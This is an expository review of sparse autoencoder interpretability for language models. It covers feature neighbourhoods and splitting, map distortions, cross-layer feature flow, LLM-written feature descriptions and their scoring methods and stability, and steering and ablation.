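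The neighbourhood of a feature that represents inner conflict had one part about balancing tradeoffs and, close to it, another about opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were relatively far from both. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature included features for vaccines, particular diseases and organ systems, and a separate cluster about immunity in the legal and social sense.

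These neighbours are related in different ways. Alcatraz shares a location with the bridge, Skye shares only a category with it, and legal immunity and immunology share little more than a word and a loose idea of protection. A reader can't tell from the cosine alone which kind of relationship a neighbour has, and has to open the neighbour's own entry to find out.

Templeton and colleagues report that close features consistently shared a meaning or context. They support this with worked examples and an interactive map, which are good evidence that meaningful neighbourhoods exist but don't show how common they are. Counting the related neighbours of randomly chosen features, and comparing the results with random pairs, would have been more useful for judging an unfamiliar entry.

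### Feature splitting

Many features that point in similar directions are narrower versions of what a smaller dictionary would treat as a single feature. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their dictionary of about 1 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in its place in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. This is called feature splitting, and the new features typically lie close to the original and to one another.

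A list of neighbours therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. If a catalogue shows ten neighbours per feature, the list for a San Francisco feature in the largest dictionary could consist entirely of the ten other San Francisco features. The smallest dictionary has only one San Francisco feature, so its neighbours would have to be about other cities or subjects. Besides splitting old features, larger dictionaries can add new ones. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features near the bridge feature, and none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them.

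Peng and colleagues suggest why split features lie close together. Suppose a model represents cats as p + c and dogs as p + d, where p, c and d are at right angles to each other, and both animals are equally common. The best directions depend on how many of the dictionary's features are available for pets. The table gives these directions before scaling to length 1.

| Features available | Directions learned | Cosine of cat and dog features | Active on a text about a cat |
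|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2p + c + d | (no separate features) | The single pet feature |
| 2 | p + c and p + d | 0.5 | Cat |
| 3 | p, c and d | 0 | Pet and cat |

In the dictionary with two features, the cat and dog features point in similar directions because each contains the pet direction. There is no longer a separate feature for pets in general. The single feature in the smallest dictionary has a cosine of 0.87 with each of these two features. In the dictionary with three features, the general pet feature returns and the cosines fall to zero.

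If this account is right, the list that shows how features are related can change from the neighbour list to the co-firing list as a dictionary grows. When there are only cat and dog features, they are obvious neighbours but never fire together on a text about one animal. If the dictionary also has a pet feature, it fires with both of the others but isn't close to either. A catalogue with only one of the lists would miss how the features are related at one of the two dictionary sizes.

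A strict limit on the number of active features may also cause splitting. The two-feature solution needs only one active feature per text, while the three-feature solution needs two. An SAE with such a limit may therefore learn the mixed directions even if it has enough features for the separate ones.

### Features for word beginnings

Peng and colleagues tested their account on words grouped by their first letters. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the output of gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a text into a single vector, and ran the 200,000 most frequent English words through it. For "a" and for each of 22 two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", they picked the feature that best identified the words with that beginning. One feature was the best for both "ac" and "ak", which left 22 features and 231 pairs.

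The median cosine between these features was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072. The cosine between two random directions in this model's 3,072 dimensions typically differs from zero by about 0.018. The median in the smaller dictionary is about eight times that, while the median in the larger one is no higher than we would expect from unrelated features.

The features' behaviour also followed the pattern in the pet example. In a dictionary of 512 features, the best "a" feature fired on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". At 2,048 features this fell to 24%, because separate features fired on words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. At 131,072 features it was 95%. The "ab" feature in the dictionary of 2,048 was approximately 0.85 times the "ab" direction of the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, and the "ap" feature was a similar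 mixture. If the underlying directions were at right angles, the shared "a" components alone would give the two features a cosine of about 0.12.

However, the larger dictionary could also use 128 features per text instead of 64. In a related test, the researchers gave small dictionaries the higher limit too, and the general "a" feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. The fall in cosines may therefore be due as much to the higher limit as to the larger dictionary. The researchers also didn't require the selected features to identify their word beginnings well, so some of the 231 pairs may include features that do so poorly.

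Even with these reservations, the result suggests that features with a low cosine can still be related. Features for "ap" and "ad" words are closely related in spelling, yet Peng and colleagues found that such pairs could have cosines near or below zero. The relationships still appeared in the firing patterns. In the same large dictionary, they used co-firing to find 114,762 pairs in which one feature was a more general version of the other, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

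They also reinterpret the neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. In their view, the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near it because each contains a common direction for the area, which an SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would have separated out. This prediction is clear, but an embedding model is a weak test of it because the SAEs were trained on the model's final output, so there are no later layers for similar directions to affect in similar ways. In the middle of a language model, related features may lie close together because the model itself uses similar directions for them, and in that case no change to the SAE would remove the similarity.

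### What a flat map distorts

Catalogues often draw features as points on a two-dimensional map so readers can see a feature's neighbours at a glance. They usually make the map with UMAP, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours.

A flat map of features can't avoid some distortion, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another. If the eleven San Francisco features all had the same cosine with one another, the map would still have to draw some pairs closer than others, and a reader might see subgroups that don't exist.

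Yan, Liu and colleagues describe two such errors in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. Maps can separate similar features, and they can put dissimilar ones in the same cluster. A map of a whole dictionary also has so many points that they cover one another. In one example from Gemma 2 2B, two features about music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the map distorted how close they were. Yan and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, so their findings don't show that most of a map is misleading.

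The problem also affects parts of the 2024 descriptions. Templeton and colleagues describe the immunology neighbourhood by moving down and to the left or right across a map. Cosines determine which features belong to the neighbourhood, but a reader should check the cosines again before relying on how the map arranges those features.

Yan and colleagues offer an alternative, a graph called a ball mapper. The method chooses some features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, in the original space, until the balls cover every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and a line connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. One node in their graph contained features for sugar, honey and bees, and so linked the food features to the animal features. Since the graph doesn't have to represent every distance on a flat page, it avoids some of the false gaps and clusters.

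The graph has weaknesses too. A larger radius merges groups and a smaller one splits them, and by default the tool shrinks the radius until no node holds more than five features. The tool also selects features by comparing their written descriptions with a list of concepts, so a feature with a bad description may never appear. A search for "fox", for example, consistently returned Fox News, with wolf as its nearest neighbour. For a question about one feature, a list of neighbours with their cosines is safer than either picture.

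### Do similar directions mean similar text?

Features that point in similar directions may fire on quite different text. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) examined this in GPT-2 small in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*. They grouped 2,048 features from layer 6 in three ways and checked which groups matched the kinds of token around the features' activations.

The first grouping used the cosine similarity of decoder directions. The second used token histograms, which count the 30 most common tokens near each feature's stronger activations. The third used a graph of those tokens for each feature, with a line between two tokens if they occurred near each other at least three times. The researchers compared the graphs by their patterns of connection and ignored which tokens the nodes stood for, so two features could have similar graphs without sharing any tokens.

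Each method divided the features into ten clusters. The researchers labelled a feature "symbolic" if most of its tokens were punctuation, digits or white space, "alphabetic" if most were made of letters, and "numeric" or "mixed" in a few other cases. A cluster's purity is the share of its features that have its most common label. Overall purity averages this over all features. The other two columns each average it over the clusters where the column's label is the most common.

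| Method | Symbolic purity | Alphabetic purity | Overall purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token histogram | 0.894 | 0.749 | 0.854 |
| Graph patterns | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.760 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.754 |

The zero means that the decoder method produced no cluster in which alphabetic features were the most common, so the overall purity of 0.754 is probably just the share of symbolic features in the sample. If every cluster is mostly symbolic, the purity equals that share however the features are divided, and putting all 2,048 in one cluster would give the same score. Two variants of the graph method that also lost their alphabetic cluster scored 0.754, which supports this reading.

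On that reading, the graph method correctly placed only about 12 more features than a single cluster would, and the token histogram about 205 more. But the histogram had a large advantage because the researchers derived the labels from the same tokens it counts. Its high score is better understood as a check that the labels work than as evidence that it is a better method.

The failure of decoder cosine is more informative, but directions could still contain information about text. Li and colleagues could predict from a feature's direction which large co-firing group it belonged to. In the test that decoder cosine failed, an algorithm had to find ten groups without being told what to look for, and something other than token type may separate the directions more strongly. Clusters of about 200 features also provide little evidence about the five or ten nearest neighbours that a catalogue shows.

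The study also covers only one layer of one old model, and its corpus is about 79,000 tokens of artificial text made from templates for code, web addresses, emails and several languages. It still supports a narrow but useful conclusion, that a group of features with similar directions need not fire around similar tokens.

### Can cosines trace features from layer to layer?

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested whether similar directions can reveal which features help to produce a feature in the next layer. Their main experiment used layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The researchers trained a separate SAE at three points, each with 33,024 features, and looked for triples of the form

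s + u → t

The state feature s is active in the residual stream after layer 7, the update feature u in the layer 8 MLP's output, and the target feature t in the residual stream after layer 8. If a triple in the atlas is correct, t should depend on u when s is active.

There are about 36 trillion possible triples, far too many to test. The researchers ran 20 million tokens through the model and considered only strong features on each token, which still gave 199 million candidates. They scored these as follows:

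interaction score = ( E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t] ) / std(t)

E[t | s, u] is the target's average activation on tokens where both s and u are active, the other averages are defined the same way, and std(t) is the target's standard deviation. If the target averages 6 with both features, 2 with the state feature, 3 with the update feature and 1 overall, the numerator is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. A positive score means the target is stronger when both features are active than you would expect from the two separate averages. Removing rare and weak cases left 262,735 triples.

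They then ablated the update feature on tokens where both s and u were active, and measured the target again. With t̃ for the target's activation after the ablation, the ablation score is

A = ( E[t | s, u] − E[t̃ | s, u] ) / std(t)

If the target falls from 6 to 1 and its standard deviation is 2, A is 2.5. The researchers counted an effect as strong if A was at least 2 or at most −2, so an ablation that greatly raised the target also counted.

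The next table groups the triples by the cosine between the decoder directions of the update and the target. The last row is calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Triples in Pythia-160M | Number | Strong effects | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% |
| Update–target cosine at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |
| Update–target cosine at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% |
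| Update–target cosine below 0.5 | 256,880 | 34,249 | 13.3% |

A high cosine raises the chance of a strong effect almost fivefold, while a low cosine lowers it only from 14.5% to 13.3%. Most strong effects came from triples with low cosines because most triples had low cosines. In 88.0% of the strong cases, both the state and the update had a cosine below 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4.

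Droste and colleagues conclude that many transitions depend on the state and update features jointly, so comparing two directions cannot find them. This is plausible. For example, if a target fires only when its input exceeds 1, and the state and the update each contribute 0.6, neither is enough alone but both together are. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ablated the state feature instead and measured the effect on the update feature. The effect was strong for 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, which is good evidence that what the MLP adds depends on what was there before.

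But some of the low cosines have a simpler explanation. The main ablation subtracts the update's vector from the residual stream after layer 8 and applies the target's encoder to the result. The change in the target therefore depends on its encoder direction, while the study's cosines use its decoder direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the feature had decoder direction (1, 0) and encoder direction (1, −0.75). An update in direction (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with that decoder, yet removing one unit of it raises the feature's activation by 0.75. Comparing the update's decoder with the target's encoder might predict many of the effects that the study's cosines did not predict, without using the state.

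The threshold for a strong effect may also be easier to reach than it sounds. The average feature in these dictionaries fires on 0.3% of tokens. If the standard deviation covers all tokens and the feature always fires at the same strength, changing its activation by about 11% is enough for a score of 2. So an update can have a "strong" effect without creating or removing the target. The triples also aren't independent, since the same update and target can appear in many triples with different states.

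A second experiment, on layers 21 and 22 of Google's Gemma-3-4B, gave a weaker result. The researchers had 231,198 triples but ablated only the 30,000 with the highest interaction scores. Of these, 12,139 had strong effects, and in 53.6% of those, both cosines were below 0.7. Both were below 0.4 in only 18.9% of the strong cases, compared with 62.1% in Pythia. Preselecting the Gemma triples may account for part of the difference between the models.

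In Gemma, update–target cosines would have been a fairly good guide to which triples had strong effects. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the strong effects. The 30,000 with the highest state–target cosines included 13.8%, hardly more than the 13% expected from choosing 30,000 of the 231,198 triples at random.

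## How is an entry turned into a written description, and how is the description tested?

Nobody could read the examples and neighbours of millions of features, so most catalogues use two language models to write and test the descriptions. The explainer reads some of a feature's examples and writes a description. The scorer uses the description to predict where the feature fires, and the accuracy of these predictions is the description's score. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 to describe neurons, and other researchers soon applied it to SAE features.

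### From examples to a phrase

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released open-source software that does this for SAE features. It works in four steps:

1. Choose excerpts on which the feature fires.
2. Mark the activating tokens in each excerpt with double angle brackets.
3. Ask the explainer what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the description to the scorer along with new excerpts, and compare its predictions with the feature's real activations.

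In one of EleutherAI's examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so the feature appears to fire on idioms. Without the marks, the explainer would have only text about a man finding something, people laughing and a remark about Scotland.

Examples alone are sometimes not enough to describe a feature. One feature of a Pythia model fired on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but it promoted the tokens "her", "she" and "herself". The explainer, Llama 3 70B, found no pattern in the examples and corrected its description once it saw the promoted tokens. For most features, though, extra information didn't help. When EleutherAI added activation values, promoted tokens and a step of written reasoning, scores did not improve significantly, and the explainer often gave too much weight to irrelevant details and wrote vaguer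 descriptions.

The label also depends on which explainer writes it. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* recipe, which combines a 24-token excerpt with the most promoted tokens, produces labels of a word or two. For one feature in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The excerpt shown beside both labels contains "study population was non-consecutively included", which fits either one. For a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, two explainers from different companies both wrote "consciousness". Such agreement is encouraging, but checking whether a label is right requires further excerpts.

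### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The OpenAI method scores a description by simulation. A scorer reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on every token of new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the real values.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for each token. EleutherAI tested two cheaper methods:

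- In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts, five from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, and 20 random excerpts on which it didn't fire.
- In fuzzing, every excerpt activates the feature and has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are right. EleutherAI marked 50 excerpts correctly and 20 incorrectly.

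At July 2024 prices, writing descriptions for a million features would have cost $160. Having GPT-4o mini judge five excerpts per feature would have cost $125 by detection or fuzzing and $4,700 by simulation. A full test by detection or fuzzing uses 70 excerpts per feature, or 14 rounds of five, so it would have cost $1,750, about eleven times as much as writing the descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar ratio, with $5 spent on describing 540 features and $45 on scoring the descriptions.

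Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, but their scores can't simply replace simulation scores. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that fuzzing is closer to simulation than detection is. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so simulation mostly means identifying the tokens where it is active, which is nearly the same task as fuzzing. A description that names the right tokens but leaves out the context they need can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

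In EleutherAI's fuzzing tests, the scorer usually accepted correct marks but failed to reject incorrect ones, even though these were on random tokens. A scorer that accepted everything would be right on 50 of the 70 excerpts, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, which would be 50% for such a scorer.

### Neighbours as counterexamples

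A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences containing "stop", and the feature fires on 20 of them, 12 with "don't" and 8 with "won't". A broad description that covers all 100 sentences has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%. A narrow description that covers only the 12 with "don't" has a precision of 100%, but its recall is 60% because it misses the 8 with "won't".

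Both descriptions can be tested by detection, using the 20 activating sentences and 20 others. If the others are chosen at random, they will almost certainly not contain "stop", so the broad description gets a perfect score. If they contain phrases such as "bus stop" instead, the broad description wrongly matches all of them.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy, random sentences | Balanced accuracy, other uses of "stop" |
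|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100% | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Simulation can fail in the same way. If the test texts are mostly ones that activate the feature, the correlation between the broad description's predictions and the real activations will be close to 1. Over all 100 sentences with "stop", it would be about 0.44.

Hard negatives are counterexamples that resemble a feature's real examples, and a catalogue's list of nearest directions is a good place to find them. Because of feature splitting, a loose description of a feature would often wrongly include the texts that activate its neighbours. For example, a description of a Monday feature should exclude the texts that activate the Tuesday feature.

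In 2024, EleutherAI tried using texts that activate a feature's neighbours as counterexamples, but left the results out of its main findings because its method didn't fully account for features that fire together. A text isn't a counterexample if the tested feature also fires on it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using texts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires but the tested feature does not. Its test uses up to 50 of these for each feature, alongside 50 random negatives. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Mistral family, write descriptions and score each other's.

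Hard negatives can also expose faults in the dictionary. If absorption stops a California feature from firing on "San Francisco", texts about San Francisco become hard negatives for it. A scorer given the description "California" will wrongly predict that the feature fires on these texts, which lowers the description's score. The low score is correct, since the description doesn't predict when the feature fires, but the only way to improve it is to use an awkward description such as "California, except San Francisco".

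*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) mentions a related test for "descriptive collision", which checks whether a description also fits unrelated features. The earlier Llama 3.1 8B entry described as "concepts of similarity and relationships between items or ideas" would be a good candidate for this test.

### Strongest examples or a wider range?

The examples given to the explainer affect how broad its description is. EleutherAI tried the 10, 20 or 40 strongest excerpts, samples from the top 200, samples from all activating excerpts, and a mixture. On GPT-2, descriptions based only on the strongest excerpts were too narrow and missed many of the weaker activations, so they scored lower than descriptions based on the whole range.

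As EleutherAI points out, this comparison favours the wider sample because the test excerpts also came from the whole range. The test is fair if a description should cover everything that activates the feature, but less so if it needs to cover only strong activations. Taking examples evenly from different activation levels can also lead to descriptions that are too broad, according to a review of earlier work in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

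*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the activation distribution.

### Why descriptions fail

A single score can't show what is wrong with a description. Puri and colleagues therefore use four measures in FADE:

- Clarity is high if texts written to match the description activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
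- Responsiveness is high if natural texts that express the described concept activate the feature more than those that don't.
- Purity is high if the feature's strongest activations all come from texts that express the concept.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept, which is a test of the feature's effects rather than its examples.

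Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

score = |2P − 1|

Here P is the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more than a random text without it. The printed formula counts ties as losses, so a feature that never activates would get a perfect score. Counting each tie as half a win gives such a feature the correct score of 0.

Purity is an average over the texts that have the concept. With all texts ranked from highest to lowest activation, each text that has the concept contributes the share of texts up to and including it that also have the concept. If the first, second and fourth texts have the concept and no others do, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92.

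In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, was described only as "belt". Suppose a language model writes ten sentences about belts, and only one uses the expression. If the feature doesn't fire on any of the other texts, P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and clarity is only 0.10. But responsiveness and purity were high, because the natural texts that activated the feature did contain the word. Random texts seldom mention belts of any kind, so they couldn't reveal that the description was too broad, just as random sentences couldn't reveal this about the description of "stop".

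Other descriptions fail because the feature itself is hard to summarise. One feature fires strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words, so both clarity and purity are low. A better explainer could correct "belt" but could do much less for this feature.

The next table compares the average scores of Puri and colleagues' descriptions with those of Neuronpedia's. The features come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, in dictionaries of two sizes.

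| Descriptions | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,384 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,536 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,536 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity fell most in the larger dictionary, probably because narrower features need more exact descriptions. Puri and colleagues' descriptions did better than Neuronpedia's on all three measures, but the team had an advantage because it had used FADE to improve its prompts.

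Clarity rose with a stronger explainer, from 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Increasing the number of excerpts from 5 to 50 raised it only from 0.56 to 0.60, and adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised it from 0.53 to 0.61.

To check what simulation scores miss, Puri and colleagues also took neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that already had descriptions and simulation scores, and compared the top 10% by simulation score with the whole sample. The top group scored only slightly higher on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity. A neuron with a high simulation score may therefore still respond to several unrelated things.

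### How stable are the scores?

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether features keep their scores when researchers change the details of the test. They used Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with one of 65,536. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and varied five things:

- Corpus: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each.
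- Draw: five random samples of ten excerpts from each feature's strongest 100.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- Wording: three paraphrases of each description.
- SAE type: three designs.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table shows how much of the variance in scores came from each choice.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
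| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Researchers often use such scores to compare types of SAE, but the type accounted for at most 15% of the variance. The figures in each row add up to about 100%, with no share for lasting differences between features, so they are best read as shares of the variance from these five choices. A few values differ in the paper's main text, which gives, for example, 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores.

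Some dependence on the corpus is reasonable, because a feature for program code should score poorly on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text, and a new random sample should not change how interpretable a feature is.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured stability directly with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and near 0 if one feature's scores are no more alike than scores from different features. Across draws, it was close to zero for simulation and purity, and 0.18 or less for detection. Across paraphrases, detection scores were stable (0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus), but fuzzing scores were not (0.24 and 0.27). For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another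 about as much as random lists would.

A feature's simulation score can vary widely even when its description barely changes. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to almost identical descriptions, but the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the texts used for scoring.

The averages support this explanation. Pythia's mean simulation score was 0.08 in one draw and 0.52 in another. Each average covers more than 200 features, so choosing each feature's excerpts independently at random would change the mean by only a few hundredths. Something shared by all features in a run, such as the scoring texts, probably changed. The large difference between draws is therefore a strong reason not to compare separate runs, but weaker evidence that it matters which excerpts the explainer is given.

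The tests were also small. Detection used up to ten activating excerpts and ten others, so changing one answer could move a score by 0.05. Within each draw, the standard deviation between Pythia features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so one answer could move a feature from average to clearly above average. Larger tests, such as EleutherAI's with 70 excerpts, should be more stable, although van der Ben and colleagues didn't check this.

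One recommendation is to repeat a test with several random draws of excerpts and treat the scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. Researchers should also report the corpus, how they sampled excerpts, the number of draws and the explainer. A single score beside a description in a catalogue is not a sound basis for choosing one feature over another.

### Testing descriptions on labelled texts

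Another check starts with texts whose subject is already known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of texts labelled yes or no. For each dataset, they searched a dictionary of about 131,000 Gemma 2 9B features for the one that best separated the two groups, and had GPT-4o describe it. They measured the separation by AUC, which here is roughly the chance that a random "yes" text activates the feature more than a random "no" text. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

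Feature 50817 had an AUC of 0.989 on a dataset about Italy, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it fires on Italian concepts. GPT-4o had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues don't trace the cause of the mismatch, but the strongest excerpts may have been citations with Italian names, which GPT-4o described without mentioning the nationality.

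The description of feature 122774, "mentions of living rooms", was nearly right. Its AUC was 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French. They then tried "living room" in 15 other languages and found that the feature fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one, so the description should have included the language. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model may show this bias, treating a feature for English text as representing the concept itself but mentioning the language when the same kind of feature fires on text in another language.

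A high AUC can also mislead. One feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. A labelled dataset can therefore show that a description is wrong, but its labels can't provide a good description unless the two groups differ only in the labelled property.

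### Describing a feature from its direction

Some newer explainers need no examples of the feature they describe. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first appeared November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained language models to describe a feature from its direction alone. The researchers insert the direction into the explainer's input in place of a token and ask what kind of text activates the feature. They train the explainer to answer with the feature's Neuronpedia description.

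The main experiment used features of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 131,000 per layer. The researchers kept 1,550 features out of training and tested the new descriptions of them. GPT-4.1 mini rated how similar each description was to Neuronpedia's, and a simulator used the description to predict the feature's activations. The table gives both results on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Source of description | Similarity to Neuronpedia's | Simulation |
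|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Copied from the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia | 100 | 43.3 |

Copying the description of the nearest feature worked fairly well, so some of the trained explainer's success may come from recognising features similar to those it was trained on. But the explainer did much better than copying. With only 0.8% of the training features, it reached a similarity score of about 54, or 71% of its final score. Copying reached 58.5 with all of the training features.

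Llama 3.1 8B described its own features well, and Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77.0 for similarity. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 at first, but 74.1 after the researchers trained a map from Llama 3.1 8B's activations to its own. Similar internal representations therefore seem to matter more than the size of the model writing the descriptions.

A trained explainer is useful in practice mainly because it can describe a new feature without searching a corpus for examples. It can also describe directions that aren't in any dictionary. For complete activation vectors from ordinary text, its simulation score was 49.7, compared with 38.9 for copying the nearest feature's description.

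The evidence that the explainer's descriptions are better than Neuronpedia's is weak. The simulation scores differ by only 1.8 points, and Li, Guo and colleagues had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia descriptions, so descriptions in that style may score higher regardless of their precision. The similarity ratings are also somewhat generous, because GPT-4.1 mini had instructions to choose the top rating when in doubt between the top two. To check these ratings, one person looked at 100 pairs of features and judged which of the explainer's two descriptions better matched its Neuronpedia counterpart. The person and GPT-4.1 mini agreed on 64 pairs and had opposite preferences on only 3. Counting near-matches as partial agreement raised the agreement rate from 64% to 81%.

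The researchers also examined 100 of the trained explainer's descriptions that GPT-4.1 mini had rated completely unrelated to Neuronpedia's. They blamed the trained explainer for about 27% of these low ratings. In another 18%, the feature fired too rarely to characterise well, and in 11% GPT-4.1 mini had made a mistake. In the remaining 44% or so, the Neuronpedia description was ambiguous or wrong. For example, one feature fired on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but Neuronpedia linked it to computational or algorithmic processes. The 44% isn't an error rate for Neuronpedia as a whole, since the sample included only descriptions with the lowest rating.

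*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a later method of the same kind, tries to remove bad descriptions before training. A language model compares each description with marked excerpts and rejects vague phrases such as "things" or "context words", as well as descriptions that fit only the sentence's overall topic. It also rejects features whose marked tokens have unrelated meanings. This filter should give the explainer better descriptions to learn from, but it removes many of the features that are hardest to describe, so high scores on the remaining features would be weak evidence of how well the method works on a whole catalogue.

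## Does an entry reveal what the feature controls?

A description based on top examples can be right about when a feature fires and still give little idea of what the model will do if someone raises the feature's activation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes words about war. This helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the top examples would probably call it a business feature, though its effects alone would suggest a war feature.

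Such mismatches are possible because the encoder direction eᵢ determines when feature i fires, while the feature's effect depends on the decoder direction dᵢ and the later layers. Training connects eᵢ with dᵢ only through texts on which the feature fires, because dᵢ doesn't affect the rebuilt vector on any others. People usually steer a model on other texts, where SAE training did not constrain what adding dᵢ would do.

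### Steering and ablation

To steer with feature i, researchers choose a value v for its activation and change the activation vector x to

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

The later layers then run on x′. This changes the contribution of one feature and leaves everything else in x alone, including whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Ablation is the special case v = 0:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

A simpler way to steer is to add α dᵢ regardless of the feature's current activation. On a text where the feature is inactive, this is the same as setting v = α. Some researchers instead edit the activation inside the SAE and pass on the rebuilt vector, as in the formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). The rebuilt vector leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the original vector that the SAE fails to capture, so the model's output may change even at a steering strength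 of zero.

Ablation tests whether the model was relying on a feature for a particular text. It can't show anything on texts where the feature is inactive, and it can underestimate a feature's role when other features have the same effect. If a layer has five features for coffee, removing one may change very little. Steering tests whether raising a feature is enough to produce a behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. Negative steering goes further than ablation because an SAE's activations are never below zero, so a negative v pushes the model in a direction the feature never pushes it by itself.

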